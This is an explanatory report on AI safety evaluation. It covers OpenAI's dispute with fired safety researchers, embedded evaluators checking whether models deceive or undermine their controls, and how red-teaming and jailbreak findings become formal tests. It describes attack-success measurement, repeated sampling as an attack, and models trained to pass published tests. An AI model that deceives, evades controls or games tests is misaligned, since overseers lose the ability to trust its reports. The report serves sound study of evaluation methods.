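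Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during it. It says Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood then. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that senior staff knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard one of OpenAI's models was to monitor.

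OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the specific violations.

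The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Only Korbak says that OpenAI gave contact with METR as the reason, so the case is weak evidence that the company punished all three for talking to an evaluator. OpenAI calls the policies clear but hasn't shown what they said about an outside investigation. Both sides could be partly right if the general rules on sensitive information were clear but nobody had worked out how they applied to an investigator the company had invited in. In that case, an employee could break a rule while doing the job as assigned.

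The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, along with protocols for discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publication.

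The terms differ between evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Most of this work examines what models tend to do on their own, rather than the best they can do or how well they resist jailbreaks.

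NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme doesn't provide employee-level access, but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. He adds that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman had promised. Apollo Research did obtain the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something Apollo needs, Apollo can say so, and readers can judge its findings accordingly.

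## How an informal finding becomes a formal evaluation

Many language model failures became known because somebody noticed a strange reply and shared it. A formal evaluation needs a set of test items, a fixed way of running them and a rule for grading the replies, so that different people who test the same model get about the same result.

### Informal testing

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The interviewees included research scientists, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others used terms like alchemy or scrying. Most did it for fun. One described starting with a question like "would it do this?" and losing an hour or two to trial and error.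 Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

This kind of testing is fast and broad. The interviewees traded ideas in group chats and on social media, and people found failures within hours of each big release. Even professional red teamers built their first tools by watching what Twitter users did. But most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should. Much of what they knew circulated as screenshots. Their prompts were also "fragile" because developers kept updating the models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. The researchers found their interviewees through public posts, so the study shows little about people who attack models in private.

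Some informal tests are more regular. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison asked 16 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code (Willison, 2024, *Pelicans on a bicycle*). He chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such file existed for the models to have learned from. He has given the same prompt to most major models since. He meant the test as a joke, but for a while the more useful models tended to produce the better drawings. In April 2026 he decided that this loose connection no longer held, because a small version of the Chinese model Qwen drew a better pelican than Anthropic's latest model, and he doubted that it was more useful.

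Public events can produce many findings at once. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' report on the 2023 contest at DEF CON, where 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models in two and a half days. They sent in 2,702 submissions, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. The chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. The next year's contest was closer to a formal evaluation. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the organisers asked for flaws missing from the model card instead of one-off jailbreaks. A model card sets out what a model is supposed to be good at.

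### Why a striking transcript is not a measurement

A transcript can prove that a failure exists, and sometimes that is enough reason to act. If a chatbot reveals one customer's password, the company doesn't need to know how often this happens before fixing it.

A transcript can't show how common a failure is, because somebody selected it. Suppose 10,000 people each try 20 prompts on a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts. Together they will see about 20 failures, any of which could spread online. If the model failed once in ten prompts, they would see about 20,000. Somebody who saw only the most striking screenshot couldn't tell these two models apart.

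An informal finding lacks a denominator, the count of all attempts, including the dull ones. The DEF CON organisers had that count, and contestants made about one submission for every six conversations. But that fraction isn't a failure rate, because contestants chose what to try and what to submit.

The failure may also not happen again, because a model's replies vary, the developer may have changed the model since, or the screenshot may leave out earlier messages that led to the reply. Dataset builders interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had the same trouble in their research. A prompt might get a harmful reply in one run and not in the next, and they were unsure whether to call such a prompt adversarial.

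### A practice without a standard

Organised red teaming has some of the same problems. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to structure it or how to assess the results. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while some expert teams worked for six or seven months. People with little time tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

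Reporting was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its costs. All six found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The researchers warn that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about safety comes close to "security theater". They don't dismiss the practice, since more systematic methods seemed to have missed the problems it found. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as what level of risk is acceptable and who must fix the problems.

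One of those questions is what instructions the testers receive. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much those instructions matter. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways the instructions differ. The instructions range from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some define the harm, while others leave the tester to decide what counts.

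The researchers then ran an experiment in which a language model rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. The least detailed version specified only the kind of harm, the next a subtype, and the most detailed one specific harm. This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. After excluding responses that had failed for technical reasons, the researchers had another model grade the remaining 20,812.

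| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Least: 18.3%; middle: 16.1%; most: 17.3% |
| Length | Short: 18.0%; medium: 14.9%; long: 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With: 21.7%; without: 14.4% |
| Definition of the harm | With: 15.1%; without: 18.7% |

The most detailed instructions were more successful than moderately detailed ones only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell steadily as detail increased. Length was the strongest predictor of success, and short instructions were more successful than long ones after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

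The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail than for examples and definitions, because the researchers set the first two experimentally. They didn't vary examples and definitions separately, since each of the five original texts either had them or didn't. The apparent benefit of examples could therefore come from something else in the texts that contained them. Another limitation is that the attacker was a language model, and people might respond to instructions differently. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

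The kind of harm testers looked for affected an attack's success nearly as much as the choice of model, though both effects were moderate. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. All the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. An exercise may find few harms of some kind because nobody asked the testers to look for them.

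### Comparing two success rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same quantity, and each must measure it accurately. A comparison that breaks the first condition is like a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another.

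In one published comparison, one attack method scored 31% and another 89% on the same model. The first method got one reply per request, while the second got 392, from which a program picked the most promising one for grading. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Most of the gap between the methods could therefore come from the number of tries.

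The researchers tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was graded harmful. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored about 88% on that model, though with a slightly different grader. A new method therefore has to beat simple repetition before anyone can credit its design for the results.

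Poor test items break the second condition. Those 160 requests came from an earlier study, which had labelled them all as harmful. One asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence, which most people would consider a harmless business question. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A model that answered the other nine would be scored as less safe than it was.

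Grading errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the grader will on average report

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a grader judges the replies. On the first system, the grader catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. On the second, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures. The grader is right 80% of the time on each system, yet it reports a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Testers therefore have to check a grader separately on every system they compare, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

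The same researchers accept red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, but they object when someone turns those examples into a rate and ranks systems by it.

### From a screenshot to a test

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to plan a trip to Lisbon from 27 February to 2 March 2028. The assistant books a hotel for three nights, but the stay is four nights because 2028 is a leap year. The user posts a screenshot with the comment that AI can't count. A team at the company could turn this into an evaluation in nine steps.

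1. Reproduce the failure. The team sends the same request in 50 new conversations, using the same version of the model. It answers three nights in 18 of them, or 36%. With so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%, but the screenshot was no fluke.
2. Reduce it to the smallest case that still fails. The team removes the flights, the budget and Lisbon, one at a time. A one-line question about the number of nights between the two dates still fails 17 times in 50. The same question about 2027 never fails, and neither does one about June 2028. So the problem is 29 February, and the user's explanation was wrong.
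3. Name the general failure. "It can't count" is too broad, because the model counts most stays correctly. "It gets this trip wrong" is too narrow to predict anything. The team settles on "it leaves out 29 February when counting the nights or days between two dates", which it can test on new cases.
4. Write varied items. The team writes 200 questions about hotel stays, library loans and parking permits, in several leap years, languages and date formats. Ten questions reworded twenty times would also make 200 items but would reveal little more than the original ten. The team writes 50 more for finding the prompt that gets the model's best work, and leaves these out of the score.
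5. Build a grader and check it. A program compares the last number in each reply with the right answer. Two people read 100 replies and notice that the program rejects correct answers written in words. If it rejected 10% of correct answers, a model that was right 80% of the time would score only 72%. The team fixes the program and checks it again.
6. Add harmless controls, which are similar items that shouldn't trigger the failure. Here they are 200 questions about the same dates in ordinary years. They include 2100, which isn't a leap year although it divides by four.
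7. Run baselines. The team gives the same items to the previous model, to people with a calendar and to two very simple programs, so that it has something to compare the score with.
8. Set a threshold before testing a repair. The team requires 97% on the leap-year items, which is what people achieve, and at least 96% on the controls. Luck still matters with 200 items. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 97% would miss the first target about four times in ten, so a narrow miss calls for more items.
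9. Retire worn items. Some turn out to be ambiguous, because people disagree about whether a three-day loan includes the day of borrowing. Others become useless when every model gets them right, or when they appear online.

| Who or what answers | Leap-year items | Ordinary-year controls |
|---|---|---|
| A program that never counts 29 February | 0% | 100% |
| A program that always counts 29 February | 100% | 0% |
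| The previous model | 58% | 97% |
| The current model | 80% | 98% |
| People with a calendar | 97% | 98% |

The controls are necessary because without them the second program would score higher than everyone else. The current model's 80% comes from the best prompt the team found, so better prompting did not remove the failure. The travel assistant has no calendar or calculator, and the team tested the model without them. If the model had been able to run a program, it might have got everything right, and the team would have learned that it needed a tool rather than more training.

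The steps are much the same for testing a safeguard, with three changes. The harmless controls are legitimate requests on the same subject, to catch wrongful refusals. The baselines should include the request without the jailbreak, repeated as many times as the attack. Anyone outside the company needs permission before the first step, since reproducing a jailbreak means using it again.

### Conversions by AI companies

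Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how the company moved from expert sessions to automated tests. Subject-matter experts begin by describing a threat and improvising prompts. As they learn more, they settle on a standard way of testing. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on the experts' prompts. Anthropic used this method for national security risks and for misuse in elections.

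The best-known sessions were on biology. In 2023 Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to find out whether its models could provide harmful biological information. Experts' time is expensive, and a company can't repeat these sessions for every version of every model, so it makes sense to turn what the experts learned into an automated test. But testing a thousand variations on one expert's idea only makes the estimate more precise, and doesn't cover anything the expert didn't think of.

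Ahmad and colleagues describe three similar conversions at OpenAI. With the image generator DALL-E 3, red teamers found gaps in the defences against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts like theirs. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model that handles prompts before the image generator either refused each harmful prompt or rewrote it to comply with the policy. This test was easy to repeat, but because GPT-4 did both jobs, a kind of prompt that it didn't classify as harmful could be missing from the test and also go undetected by the classifier.

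The second example was a capability. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, so OpenAI built tests of whether one model could encode a message that another could read. The third was GPT-4o's voice imitation, which led OpenAI to build an automatic check for speech that departs from the approved voices. Because the red teamers had many different accents, OpenAI also used their recordings to test whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

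Gray Swan takes its test items from public competitions, where each participant chooses which model to attack and how long to keep trying. Competition results alone are therefore a poor way to compare models, so Gray Swan tries the collected attacks on every model. However, attacks devised against older models may be less effective against new ones, so a low success rate partly reflects how old the attacks are.

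Anthropic has also released two open-source tools that automate more of the process. With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools, and another model scores the transcript. Petri is mainly an exploratory tool for finding transcripts worth reading. Bloom, released that December, starts from a single behaviour the researcher has already chosen. It generates many situations in which the behaviour might appear, runs them and estimates how often it does. A team could use Petri to find an odd behaviour and Bloom to measure it, but somebody would still have to check the graders and decide what rate is acceptable.

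### What gets lost in a dataset

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had built or reused datasets for red teaming. Most saw the task as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They had good reasons to automate it. For example, one interviewee had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read.

When an informal finding becomes a formal evaluation, the back-and-forth of the conversation is often the first thing lost. Nineteen of the 22 worked with single prompts and replies, although several knew that some failures develop only over many messages. People who test by hand rarely stop at one message. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives a total for DEF CON 2023 that works out to roughly ten messages per conversation. A dataset of single prompts would miss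 any failure that took a contestant ten messages to produce.

People who reuse a dataset also adopt its definition of harm. One interviewee who drew on an existing collection mostly kept requests about illegal activity, because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another removed 100 items about copyright from the HarmBench test because he disagreed with the labels. A third found that BeaverTails, a popular dataset, listed more than 100 harmful actions, many of them the same action in different words. Each made a reasonable decision, but someone who sees only the final score won't know about these decisions.

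Context is harder to preserve. One researcher working abroad didn't know whether to label questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another asked a model in English and in Chinese whether prolonged phone use would harm his eyesight. The model gave a harsh, sarcastic warning in English but told him not to worry in Chinese. None of the interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that most of its red teaming was in English and from an American perspective. It described a four-language project with Singapore's government as one way to broaden this work.

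A yes-or-no label hides doubtful cases. A model may refuse at first and then help anyway, or confidently give made-up bomb-making instructions. Interviewees found it hard to decide whether the second case should count as harmful because the model complied, or whether only accurate, usable instructions should count. A person testing by hand can record both whether the model complied and whether its answer was usable. A dataset can too if its designers score the two separately, as the StrongREJECT grader does in part.

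Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company teams may do some of this better. Any team can reduce the loss by keeping the original conversations and the testers' notes alongside the finished items. If a score later looks odd, someone can check what the first tester noticed.

### How a published test wears out

Publishing a test can make scores rise more than the ability it measures. Its items can end up in the text that developers collect for training, so a model may answer from memory. Developers may also train a model on the published items until it passes, without fixing the general failure.

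Suppose the team publishes the 200 items in its leap-year test, and the next model scores 99% on them, well above the threshold. Someone then writes 200 new questions to the same description, and the model scores 84%. That is slightly higher than the previous 80%, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Most of the apparent improvement applies only to the questions that the developer had seen.

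Developers can reasonably train a model on known failures. Anthropic described repeatedly using one model to generate attacks and then training another to resist them, which could make the second model safer. But developers need to set some attacks aside before they start, because an attack used in training can no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

Willison's pelican test has been public long enough to raise the same suspicion that AI labs train for it. Willison (2025) replied in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that any company that did this would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw other creatures on other vehicles, and worse results there would show that the company had trained for the test.

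Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, carried out that check. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to get 48 prompts, including the famous pelican on a bicycle, and had seven models draw each prompt three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another model rated the animal, the vehicle and how well they went together, each from 1 to 5. The pelican ranked sixth of the eight animals, the bicycle fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations.

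Pelicans and bicycles might be hard to draw, so Castillo also tested whether any company did better on them than its other drawings would predict. He ran 21 comparisons, three for each company. Only one was statistically significant, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles, and chance alone would produce about one in 21. He also noticed that all 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but so did 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters used as controls, so the shared direction is weak evidence of a memorised picture.

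The experiment cost about $80 and included many of the steps in the leap-year example, such as varied items, controls and an automatic grader. Castillo did little to check the grader against human judgement, and he says the numbers mean little if it can't judge drawings reliably. The test was also too small to detect an advantage of less than about 0.6 points. It couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on this kind of drawing in general, as Google openly does, because that would raise all 48 scores together. However, a model that draws every animal better has arguably learned the skill and not the test.

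The usual defence against leaks is to keep the items private, as Gray Swan does, but then outsiders can't inspect them. An earlier team had published its requests, which is the only reason Chouldechova and colleagues could show that some labelled "harmful" were harmless. Similar mistakes in a private test might go unnoticed for years. The test's owner can reduce this risk by publishing a sample of the items, the rules for writing them and the grader's error rates. Where the instructions to red teamers are too sensitive to release, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them using the thirteen dimensions in their review.

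Private test items also become less reliable over time, though more slowly than public ones. Testing a company's model usually means sending the items to the company's servers, where its staff could in principle read them. A developer that sees its score after every attempt can also adjust the model until the score improves, without seeing any items. The test's owner therefore has to keep replacing items, which makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Running both the old and new items on the same models for a while shows how much of any change in score comes from the test itself.
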